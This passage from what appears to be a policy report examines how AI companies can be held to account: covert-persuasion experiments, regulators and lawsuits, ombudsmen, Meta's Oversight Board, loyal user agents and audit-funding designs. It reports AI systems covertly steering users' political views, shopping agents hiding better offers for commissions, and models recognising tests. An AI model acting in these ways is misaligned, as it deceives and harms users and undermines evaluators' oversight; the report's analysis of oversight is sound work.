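People were also persuaded when they noticed the attempt. They rated the open chatbot as far more intent on persuading them than a chatbot that talked about autumn, yet it still moved them by 21 points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) had already found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements. Requiring chatbots to reveal their political aims would therefore address secrecy but leave most of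 the persuasion in place.

Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They trusted it as much as before and sent about as many messages. Fear of losing customers might restrain a company a little, but few users would have left in time to protect themselves.

Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch covert persuasion by watching for more politicised answers to the same questions. That should work when a chatbot pushes everyone in the same direction. But their own chatbot argued for basic income with some users and against it with others. An auditor using one new account could miss this pattern, and an average across all users might look balanced. To detect it, auditors would need many test accounts with different histories and opinions.

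### Who can order a remedy

Outside testers can reveal a fault, but they can't make the company fix it or compensate anyone. The bodies with that power are mostly slower and harder to use.

| Mechanism | Who can use it | Usual speed | What it can order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer-protection agency | Anyone can complain, but the agency picks its cases | Months to years | An end to a practice, and sometimes refunds or fines |
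| Lawsuit | Victims and their families, and state attorneys general | Often years | Damages, or a change to the product |
| Independent product test | Anyone who reads the results | Days to weeks | Nothing |
| Child-safety audit | Parents and regulators | Weeks | Nothing, unless a law attaches consequences |
| Ombudsman | A person with a complaint, usually free of charge | Weeks to months | Compensation, if the law makes decisions binding |
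| User council | Users, through their representatives | Weeks to months | Usually nothing |
| Moving one's data to a rival | Any user who has a legal right to it | Up to a month in the EU, or longer for complex requests | Delivery of the data |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is legally unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. Hidden steering fits this definition well when the losses add up to a substantial injury, because shoppers can hardly avoid steering they can't see.

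In the summer of 2026, the FTC began an investigation that covers Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 14, it sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

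The FTC can demand documents, which no invited evaluator can do. But it looks for patterns in complaints and doesn't settle them individually, so it won't help a particular user get a refund quickly. Under its general powers, it usually can't fine a company for a first offence, although it can fine one that breaks an order the FTC later issues against it.

State attorneys general can also sue. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14 under consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). These are still allegations. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Levy notes that the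 suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. A sum that large could change how a company designs its products.

### Courts and product liability

People who have suffered serious harm can sue on their own behalf. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, was sued in 2024 over the suicide of a boy who had used its chatbots. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against makers of AI companions.

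By October 2026 Character.AI was bankrupt. In Shavell's model, a company's assets limit what victims can collect, and bankruptcy is how that limit works in practice. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that a sale could also give a buyer users' private conversations about mental health and relationships. Forty attorneys general have asked for protections in any sale. They also object that Character.AI's limits on what children can do are voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them.

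Laws can make lawsuits easier. California's SB 243 lets people harmed by violations of its companion-chatbot rules sue without waiting for a regulator and claim at least $1,000 per violation, which makes some smaller cases worth bringing. New EU product-liability rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product, and a court can presume a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The rules cover injury, including recognised psychological harm, but not a purely financial loss like the $25.

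*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, calls for a legal duty of care for chatbot companies in place of voluntary commitments. Such a duty would have continued to apply after a change of owner at Character.AI. Families would still have to prove what caused a death, often years later.

### Child-safety audits

Audits could find some of these dangers before a family has to sue. In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for parents, tested companion chatbots by posing as teenage users. It concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. Anyone could repeat such a test after an update or a change of owner.

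Short tests won't be enough. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and a lonely child may talk to the same chatbot for months. An auditor should run some test accounts for weeks and have them return to the same troubles, as a real child might.

Legislators have often preferred age checks and bans. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argues that many copy measures that had failed on social media. Ambrose, who works at a technology think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Audits fit fairly well with these proposals, since they don't require every adult to show identification. But an audit can only identify a danger, so a regulator still needs the power to make the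 company act.

### Ombudsmen, councils and the right to leave

For an ordinary complaint, an ombudsman is probably the most useful of these bodies. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service shows how one could work:

1. The customer complains to the bank or insurer, which normally has up to eight weeks to answer.
2. If she isn't satisfied, she takes the complaint to the ombudsman without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer.
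3. The ombudsman looks at both sides' evidence and decides what would be fair.
4. If she accepts the decision, it binds the company, which may have to pay compensation.

An AI ombudsman could handle complaints about double charges and bad advice from a company's chatbot in the same way. It could also take complaints from people who never chose the system, such as a claimant whose benefit payment stops after an AI system flags her. To help her, it would need power over the welfare department as well as the software company. It would be much weaker if its decisions weren't binding. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, lets users take a platform's decision to an outside dispute body, but the platform doesn't have to follow that body's ruling.

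User councils could deal with problems that no individual complaint raises, such as how flattering a chatbot should be. Most would only give advice. German works councils, which employees elect, are a stronger model. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor its staff's behaviour or performance, so the council can block a system before it harms anyone. A council for a chatbot with a billion users would be harder to set up, because its members would have little in common and the company could stop inviting them.

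A user can also switch to a rival service. EU law lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company in a form that a rival's software can read. Velez and colleagues used a more informal method. They asked participants who already used a chatbot to have it write a handoff document describing their instructions and preferences, which the researchers gave to the new service. Anyone can do the same, though a user who distrusts her old chatbot may doubt that the document is complete. Data obtained under the legal right is also incomplete, since the right doesn't cover what the company has inferred about her.

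Leaving works best against faults that users can see and that rivals don't share. A voter could have switched from Claude to ChatGPT after reading the election results. The shopper who paid $450 had no reason to switch, and the benefit claimant can't take her claim to another welfare department.

### Meta's Oversight Board

A few companies have set up their own appeal bodies, and the best known is Meta's Oversight Board. Since 2020 it has ruled on whether Facebook and Instagram were right to remove or keep particular posts. Its members are outsiders, including lawyers, journalists and academics.

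A user must first appeal to Meta. If that fails, she can appeal to the Board, which chooses a small number of cases and normally aims to decide each within 90 days. Meta must carry out a ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but Meta only has to reply to them.

The Board has shown some independence. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the company couldn't impose an indefinite penalty that wasn't in its rules. Facebook then limited the suspension to two years. Later that year the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. Like other outside checkers, an appeal body has trouble getting information from the company it checks.

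Few users ever get a ruling from the Board. In 2022 they sent it almost 1.3 million appeals, and it published 12 full decisions, or about one for every 108,000 appeals. Each decision can affect many similar posts, so the ratio understates the Board's influence. Still, the Board works more by setting precedents than by resolving individual users' complaints.

The Board's remit is also narrow. It judges posts and can't order Meta to change the algorithms that decide what people see. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, but had no power to reverse them.

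The money comes from Meta through a trust, which received $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take this money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to add more when the trust runs low. Meta also helped choose the first members.

An AI company could copy the arrangement, but its board would need different powers. Meta can restore a post it removed by mistake, but an AI company can't withdraw advice that someone has already followed, so the board would have to be able to order compensation or a change to the system. It would also need a way to sort a very large number of appeals, perhaps by grouping similar ones and ruling on each group.

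### Agents that work for the user

All these bodies act after something has gone wrong. A user's own software agent might prevent the harm by checking the price before she pays. Greenwood's *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* gives the example of Bob, who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent would compare dishwashers by Bob's criteria and ignore any commissions.

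Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, already runs a simple service of this type. Its app, Permission Slip, asks companies on a user's behalf to delete her data or stop selling it. The organisation is now working with Stanford University on agents that can shop, negotiate and switch suppliers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes plans for a neutral service to rate such agents, and for a common protocol that would connect a chatbot to memories stored outside it. Users who held these memories themselves could change chatbots without asking their old one for a handoff document.

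Every company selling an AI agent will promise that it is loyal to the user, so that loyalty needs to be tested. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) proposes a framework for evaluating loyalty from an agent's observable behaviour. In a simple test, an agent could choose between the same two offers in a mock shop 200 times, with a secret commission on the more expensive offer in half the trials. If the agent picked that offer 5 times out of 100 without the commission and 30 times out of 100 with it, the commission would be the likely cause. The agent might recognise the test, as models often do, so the testers would have to make the shop look real.

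The law could also require such agents to be loyal to their users. *Consumer Agents* (2026) argues that some may need a fiduciary duty, the strict duty that a trustee owes to a beneficiary, because people may trust them too much or be unable to judge how well they perform. A shopper who discovered a secret commission could then sue for disloyalty without proving that the product was defective. But she would still have to discover the commission, so the duty and the tests would work better together.

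Agents also need access to the companies they deal with. *Consumer Agents* gives the example of Block Party, which filtered harassment out of its users' Twitter accounts and ran into access barriers. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop Perplexity's agent from shopping on Amazon for customers. Amazon said the agent disguised itself as a human shopper and created security risks. A shop has a fair interest in knowing who is logging in, but if it can block every agent except its own, it can block those that would find customers a lower price elsewhere.

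### Programs that warn of manipulation

A less ambitious tool would read a chatbot's answers and warn the user when they seemed manipulative. Its main problem is false alarms. In the persuasion experiment, the covert chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If the tool caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would give about 31 correct warnings and 48 false ones in 1,000 conversations. With an honest chatbot, every warning would be false, and most people would soon turn the tool off.

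It's also uncertain how much a warning helps, because people changed their minds in conversations that were openly persuasive. Teaching people beforehand may work better. Reed Orchinik and David Rand reported in a 2026 paper, cited by Velez and colleagues, that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against political persuasion by AI.

For shopping, a second opinion is probably more useful than a warning about tone. A program that searched for the same item elsewhere would have found the $425 offer without having to work out whether the first agent was being manipulative.

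### Whose models, and whose users

A loyal agent may run on a model from one of the companies it is supposed to guard against. Suppose a shopping agent hides the better offer in 10% of purchases, and the user's loyal agent misses this one time in five. If the two agents' mistakes are independent, the user is misled in 2% of purchases. If both agents run on the same model and share its bias, the loyal agent might miss nearly every case, and the user would be misled in close to 10% of purchases. The loyal agent should therefore run on a model from another developer, or on an open model that the agent's maker can inspect and alter.

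The large companies are also helping to define loyalty. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* describes a workshop attended by people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa. Standards these companies help write are more likely to end up in their products, but they may also be easier to meet than standards consumers would have written alone.

Loyal agents might also leave people who don't have one worse off. The first people to install them will probably be those who already compare prices and read the small print. In an ordinary market, these careful shoppers protect everyone else to some extent, because a shop that can't tell them apart from other customers has to offer everybody a decent price. An AI seller often can tell them apart, so it could give a good price to customers whose agents negotiate for them and charge the rest more.

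Putting a loyal agent on every phone by default would help with this, although whoever chose the default would gain a lot of power. People who can't or won't use an agent could still benefit if somebody ran one for them. A debt charity, for example, could use a loyal agent to check the loans that chatbots recommend to its clients, and report any patterns to the FTC or a state attorney general.

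## Paying for outside checks

It seems fair that the companies profiting from AI should pay for outside checks. But if a company also chooses its checker, it can reward leniency without asking for it.

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and is tempted to leave it out of her report. Keeping the client is worth V to her firm, and leaving out the fault raises the chance of keeping the client by d. There is a probability p that somebody later discovers the omission, in which case the firm loses L in penalties and other business. A firm that cares only about profit will report honestly when:

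p × L > d × V

If keeping a client is worth $2 million to an audit firm, and leniency raises the chance of keeping that client from 50% to 90%, then leniency is worth $800,000. If the firm would lose $5 million on being caught, the chance of being caught has to exceed 16% for honesty to be more profitable. That is a high chance of detection to expect for an AI audit, because few outsiders see the evidence behind the report.

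Most reforms of auditing change one of these four terms. Repeating some of the auditor's tests raises p, and the threat of losing a licence raises L. Banning auditors from selling other services to their clients lowers V. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. If a public body assigns the auditor, d falls to zero because a lenient report no longer helps the auditor keep the client. Any real chance of being caught is then enough to make honesty more profitable than leniency.

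Real auditors don't care only about profit, and many AI evaluators would report a serious fault even if doing so lost them money. But bias can be unintentional, and some psychologists think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A company could also bribe an auditor it didn't choose.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from a two-year randomised trial involving factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

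Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors. The auditors measured air and water pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the factory and the regulator. Under the rules, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and one that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But a full audit cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, and factories paid about 24,000 on average. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

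The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw left 240 of them under the old scheme and put 233 under a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the average cost of a full audit and a small profit.
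3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old scheme. These checks showed that auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, a dangerous form of air pollution, Duflo and colleagues report in a summary of the trial that auditors put 7% of factories over the limit when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

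The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both schemes at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

Factories under the new scheme also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to the summary. Most of this was water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

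Duflo and colleagues trace this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70% of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases when it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report was therefore unlikely to bring these penalties on a factory slightly over the limit.

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show what central assignment would do alone. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments may have helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have done much without the repeat visits, since auditors could simply have kept the extra money.

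The drop in emissions is also less certain than the drop in false reports. Part of the measured drop comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old scheme. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though there is evidence that the extreme readings were real. The trial lasted only two years, and over time the people making the repeat visits might start to collude with the auditors.

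A tentative calculation put the costs of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. Gujarat officially adopted the reform in January 2015.

### How far the result carries over to AI

AI companies choose their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did before the trial. Illinois forbids fees that depend on an audit's result, but the developer still hires the auditor and can hire a different one next year. The EU's code of practice and the White House accord also leave the choice to the company, so d is above zero in all three cases.

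The repeat visits would be the hardest part of the reform to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later with the same equipment. Some claims about AI are almost as easy to check. Anyone could repeat the election questions that testers put to seven chatbots and compare the answers with the official dates. But METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied so much with the method that a second team could have reached a much lower figure even if METR had been careful and honest.

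Paying evaluators to match one another would be risky in such cases. They would learn to choose whatever method they expected the others to use, and two evaluators who shared a flawed test would both earn the bonus. The problem is likely to grow, because Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

One way around this is to create cases where somebody knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports the change. A version for AI might be to hide a few serious failures in a large set of test logs and pay evaluators partly for finding them. This would measure how carefully evaluators read the logs, but not how well they judge an ambiguous result.

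Random assignment also needs enough qualified checkers. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year in Gujarat, but only a few organisations can investigate a frontier developer in depth. An evaluator may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better when getting to know a client takes a lot of work, and Koivula and Tlaie would rotate AI assessors after a set period.

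An 80% improvement is unlikely in AI evaluation, because there may be less dishonesty to remove. Many of Gujarat's auditors were apparently inventing numbers, and there is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators. The effect on emissions may be even harder to reproduce, because it depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders, whereas an honest report on an AI company often has no legal consequence.

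The finding that the same audit firms reported differently when the rules changed does carry over to AI. Gujarat already had certificates, limits on repeat business and severe penalties on paper, but these didn't keep auditors honest while the factories chose and paid them.

### Credit ratings before 2008

The best-known failure of the company-pays model happened in finance. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and before the 2008 financial crisis banks paid them to rate the securities the banks wanted to sell. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top AAA rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the top ratings given to securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities collapsed along with the housing market.

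Shopping around can produce inflated ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 10% chance of mistakenly giving a bad security the top rating, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that asks all three and publishes only the best result has a 27% chance of getting a top rating for that security. An AI company could inflate its results in the same way by quietly dropping evaluators with bad news. A public register of every evaluation a company commissions would expose this, and wouldn't require a new way of paying for evaluations.

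Dishonesty or wishful thinking probably made the ratings worse still. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that within one agency, the team monitoring complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake, as the incentive condition predicts.

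The agencies' models also badly underestimated how many mortgages could default together, so conflicts of interest weren't the only cause of the failure. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake even if their funding created no conflicts. The ratings are also a warning against relying on reputation. The three large agencies had years of experience and valuable reputations to protect, and many of their top ratings were still wrong.

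Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat, but this incentive to protect their reputation wasn't enough to make the system reliable.

### Who controls the money

A checker's independence depends more on who can cut its funding than on where the funding comes from. The models below divide that power differently.

| Source of money | Who chooses the checker | Example | Main weakness |
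| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company contract | The company | Financial audits | The checker can lose the client |
| Philanthropy | Usually the checker chooses its own projects | METR | Donors can leave, and may have interests of their own |
| Taxes | The government | UK AI Security Institute | Budget cuts, political pressure and limits on pay |
| Voluntary industry pool | The managers of the pool | International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Companies can stop contributing |
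| Compulsory fees | A public body | Drug reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration | The industry may gain influence when fees are renewed |
| Review ordered by a regulator | The regulator or the company | Reviews for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority | Somebody has to suspect a problem first |
| Joint public and industry funding | Independent committees | Health Effects Institute | Either side can withdraw |
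| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer, which the company chooses | Car insurance | Insurers can't easily price catastrophes |

Funding checks through taxes completely ends the checker's financial dependence on the company, but the public then pays to check products that private companies profit from. Kalkar and colleagues also worry about political shifts and government salary caps. The caps are a serious problem in AI because few public bodies could match the salaries on offer. A METR job advertisement for researchers, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, lists a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000.

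When a regulator orders a review, the company that caused the concern pays for it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person" to examine a financial firm at the firm's expense. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the incentive condition is better met when the regulator does. With a similar power, an AI regulator could have chosen the investigators after the break-in at Hugging Face and made OpenAI pay for them. This model suits investigations better than routine checks, because someone has to notice a problem before the regulator orders a review.

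The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, and the sponsors control neither. Industry groups had challenged two studies that linked fine particles to earlier deaths, but the institute's reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed them. Sharing the cost seems especially promising for research on AI testing methods, where developers and governments both need results that the other will believe.

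### Donors and their conflicts

Philanthropy pays for much of the independent evaluation of AI today. METR says it is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The companies do give it a significant number of free tokens for using their models. Anthropic supplied some for METR's 2026 assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny.

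Free tokens tie METR to a company much less than a fee would, since METR can't pay salaries with them. But much of METR's work involves running AI models, so the tokens are still useful to it, and a company could withdraw them. METR would be more independent if a fund bought its tokens at the normal price.

The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, had raised $7.5 million by its launch towards a target of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff. Its donors included the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, described the employees as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but an employee who owns shares in one developer also has a reason to welcome rules that hurt its rivals.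 An underwriting company could gain if audits made AI easier to insure.

METR's rule doesn't remove every tie to AI wealth either, because it covers AI companies' employees but not their investors. Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz all invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. METR's listed supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded. Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving, which supports Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

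These ties don't show that anyone has influenced a finding. Such donors often give because they worry about AI, and a general grant doesn't let them edit a report. METR also promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. But a donor's worries can also distort the work if evaluators learn that alarming results attract grants. The incentive condition also applies here, where V is the value of the next grant and d is how much an evaluator raises the chance of getting it by telling the donor what they expect to hear.

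An organization that depends on one donor has a lot to lose if that donor leaves. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after one of $8.5 million in April 2025. Few other donors could replace that much money if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities.

Philanthropy still has an important advantage because it can start before any law passes. Bollinger and colleagues call sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural step towards independent monitoring, and think donors could pay for such monitoring now. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable to support a large field for long. Both views seem right. Donors are well placed to pay for the first few years of a new kind of check, but a legally required annual audit shouldn't depend on a foundation renewing its grant.

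### A compulsory pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company with $19 billion to $100 billion of such spending would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors.

This would set d close to zero for any single company. But the pool would be voluntary, so companies could stop paying after a run of harsh reports, much as Meta can decline to add money to the trust that funds its Oversight Board. A careless developer could also refuse to join and still benefit from the public confidence that its rivals had paid for.

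Compulsory fees solve both problems, and two American systems show how to collect them. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit public companies. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products.

Neither the PCAOB's fees nor the FDA's drug fees are a complete model for AI. The PCAOB's fees pay for supervising auditors, but each company still hires and pays the firm that audits its accounts. The drug fees pay for the check itself, and a company can't choose a friendlier regulator. But Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates goals with the industry, including how fast it will review drugs. An AI fund would be safer with a permanent fee formula that nobody had to renegotiate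 with the companies.

Kalkar and colleagues set out a detailed design for such a fund in November 2026. It would work roughly like this:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much checking their systems need.
2. One body decides which independent verification organisations (IVOs) are qualified. A separately governed administrator manages the money, and a public body approves its budget and fees.
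3. IVOs bid for a job by submitting a plan for the evaluation. The administrator first rules out bids that lack the necessary skill or security, and only then compares prices.
4. A committee with fixed terms oversees the choice. The company can object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't choose a replacement.
5. The administrator pays the IVO as it reaches agreed stages, such as finishing data collection and delivering the final assessment.
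6. The administrator doesn't see the findings, so it can't favour IVOs that reach convenient conclusions.

The money would go into five accounts: one for ordinary evaluations, a protected reserve for repeat tests and responses to incidents, and one each for shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration. The reserve is a particularly good idea because neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. It could have paid for another test of GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards, though the testers would still have needed access to the final version.

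Kalkar and colleagues would pay IVOs for having competent staff and following the approved plan, whereas the Gujarat scheme paid auditors for accuracy. They also rule out extra pay for finding more failures, since that could encourage evaluators to report trivial ones. These choices make sense when nobody can be sure of the right answer, but an IVO that followed a weak plan perfectly would still earn its full fee. The design therefore relies on later reviews of each IVO's work, which would affect its chances of being hired again.

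A single fund would also make every evaluator depend on one administrator for its income, and a government that controlled the appointments could cut off funding to evaluators it disliked. V would then be the value of all an evaluator's future work, not just its work for one client. Fixed terms, published rules and an annual outside audit of the fund would help, as would having some evaluators funded by donors instead.

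Most of the bodies in this design don't exist yet, and the paper doesn't specify how to divide the money among the five accounts. A legislature could start with a smaller change, letting companies keep paying for their audits but having a public body assign the auditor and set the fee. That would remove most of the conflict of interest without a large new institution.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

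AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer risks its own money when it judges how safe a developer is, whereas an auditor who approves a dangerous model may lose only some of its reputation.

Suppose the law requires a developer to carry $1 billion of cover. If the insurer sees a 1% chance each year of paying the full amount, it needs to charge at least $10 million a year. If weak safeguards raise the chance to 3%, it needs to charge at least $30 million. An insurer that overlooked the weak safeguards and charged $10 million would lose an average of $20 million a year, so it has a reason to inspect them. The developer also has a reason to fix them if the repair costs less than the extra premium.

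Brundage expects insurers to push AI companies towards audits even without a new law, and told Fortune that "insurance moves fast". Insurance and inspection have long been linked. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now test cars and many other products.

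Compulsory insurance would also ease the problem of limited assets in Shavell's model, because an insurer could pay for some of the harm that the developer can't afford to cover.

The main objection is that catastrophic AI losses are very hard to price. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn from experience, but nobody has comparable records for an AI-assisted pandemic. If one expert puts the annual chance of a $10 billion loss at 1% and another at 0.01%, the fair annual premium could be $100 million or $1 million. An insurer that charged too little might make a profit for years before anyone noticed the mistake.

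AI losses may also come all at once. A car insurer can rely on most of its customers not crashing in the same week, but a fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses in a day. Koivula and Tlaie similarly describe AI risks as systemic and global. If claims exceeded what the insurer could pay, Shavell's asset limit would apply to the insurer instead of the developer.

A partial answer is to require insurance only for losses that insurers can reasonably cover and leave the largest risks to regulators. Under American nuclear law, reactor operators carry a limited amount of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them must contribute to a shared pool, up to a legal cap. AI developers now have little financial reason to care about their rivals' safety, and a similar pool would give them one.

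Insurers also have no reason to prevent harm they won't have to pay for. Under Ball's protection from misuse lawsuits, for example, a certified developer's insurer would have little reason to check the developer's safeguards against misuse. The same is true of harms that victims never notice. Insurance could therefore work well for accidents that lead to successful lawsuits, but it can't replace audits for other kinds of harm.

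### What a year of reviews would cost

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a rough idea of the price of a serious review. At two and a half full-time people for about 11 weeks, the work came to 2.5 × 11/52 = 0.53 person-years. The rest of this example is illustrative. Suppose that a fund paid for 12 such reviews a year and that each person-year cost $500,000:

12 × 0.53 × $500,000 = about $3.2 million

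For an industry with $100 billion in annual revenue, that is about 0.003%, or $3 in every $100,000.

The $500,000 figure is a guess based on METR's advertised salaries plus something for benefits and office costs. The example leaves out costs such as computing, security, management, legal advice and the time the company's own staff spend answering questions. It also leaves out repeat tests, the fund's administration, and everything needed to monitor products and compensate users. Reviews of a different kind could take far longer. But even if the true cost were 30 times as high, it would be about $95 million, or less than 0.1% of revenue.

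Qualified evaluators may be harder to find than money. The 12 reviews would need more than six full-time evaluators, and METR had only 35 staff in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was constrained by talent, even with salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). In a forum post, Barnes, writing as elizabethbarnes, says METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff. A fund that paid for 100 reviews next year would probably get many bad ones. Steady funding for training would help more, since people are more likely to enter a profession they expect to still exist in five years.

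Spending more while companies keep control could even make checkers less honest. A larger fee can pay for better tests, but it also gives the checker more to lose by annoying the client. In the example at the start of this section, doubling the client's value to $4 million doubles the value of leniency, so the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 32% instead of 16% to deter it.

A company can have some control over an evaluation it doesn't pay for. Anthropic paid METR nothing for its assessment but could still redact it. An evaluator who needs the company's invitation risks losing it even if a public fund pays her salary. For central payment to bring d down to zero, the fund's evaluators would also need a legal right to enter the company and to publish what they find.

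## Holding the checkers to account

Evaluators with a legal right to enter AI companies and publish their findings would have a lot of power, but they might not use it well. Other industries have relied on outside checkers for decades, and some of those checkers failed badly.

### Four failures

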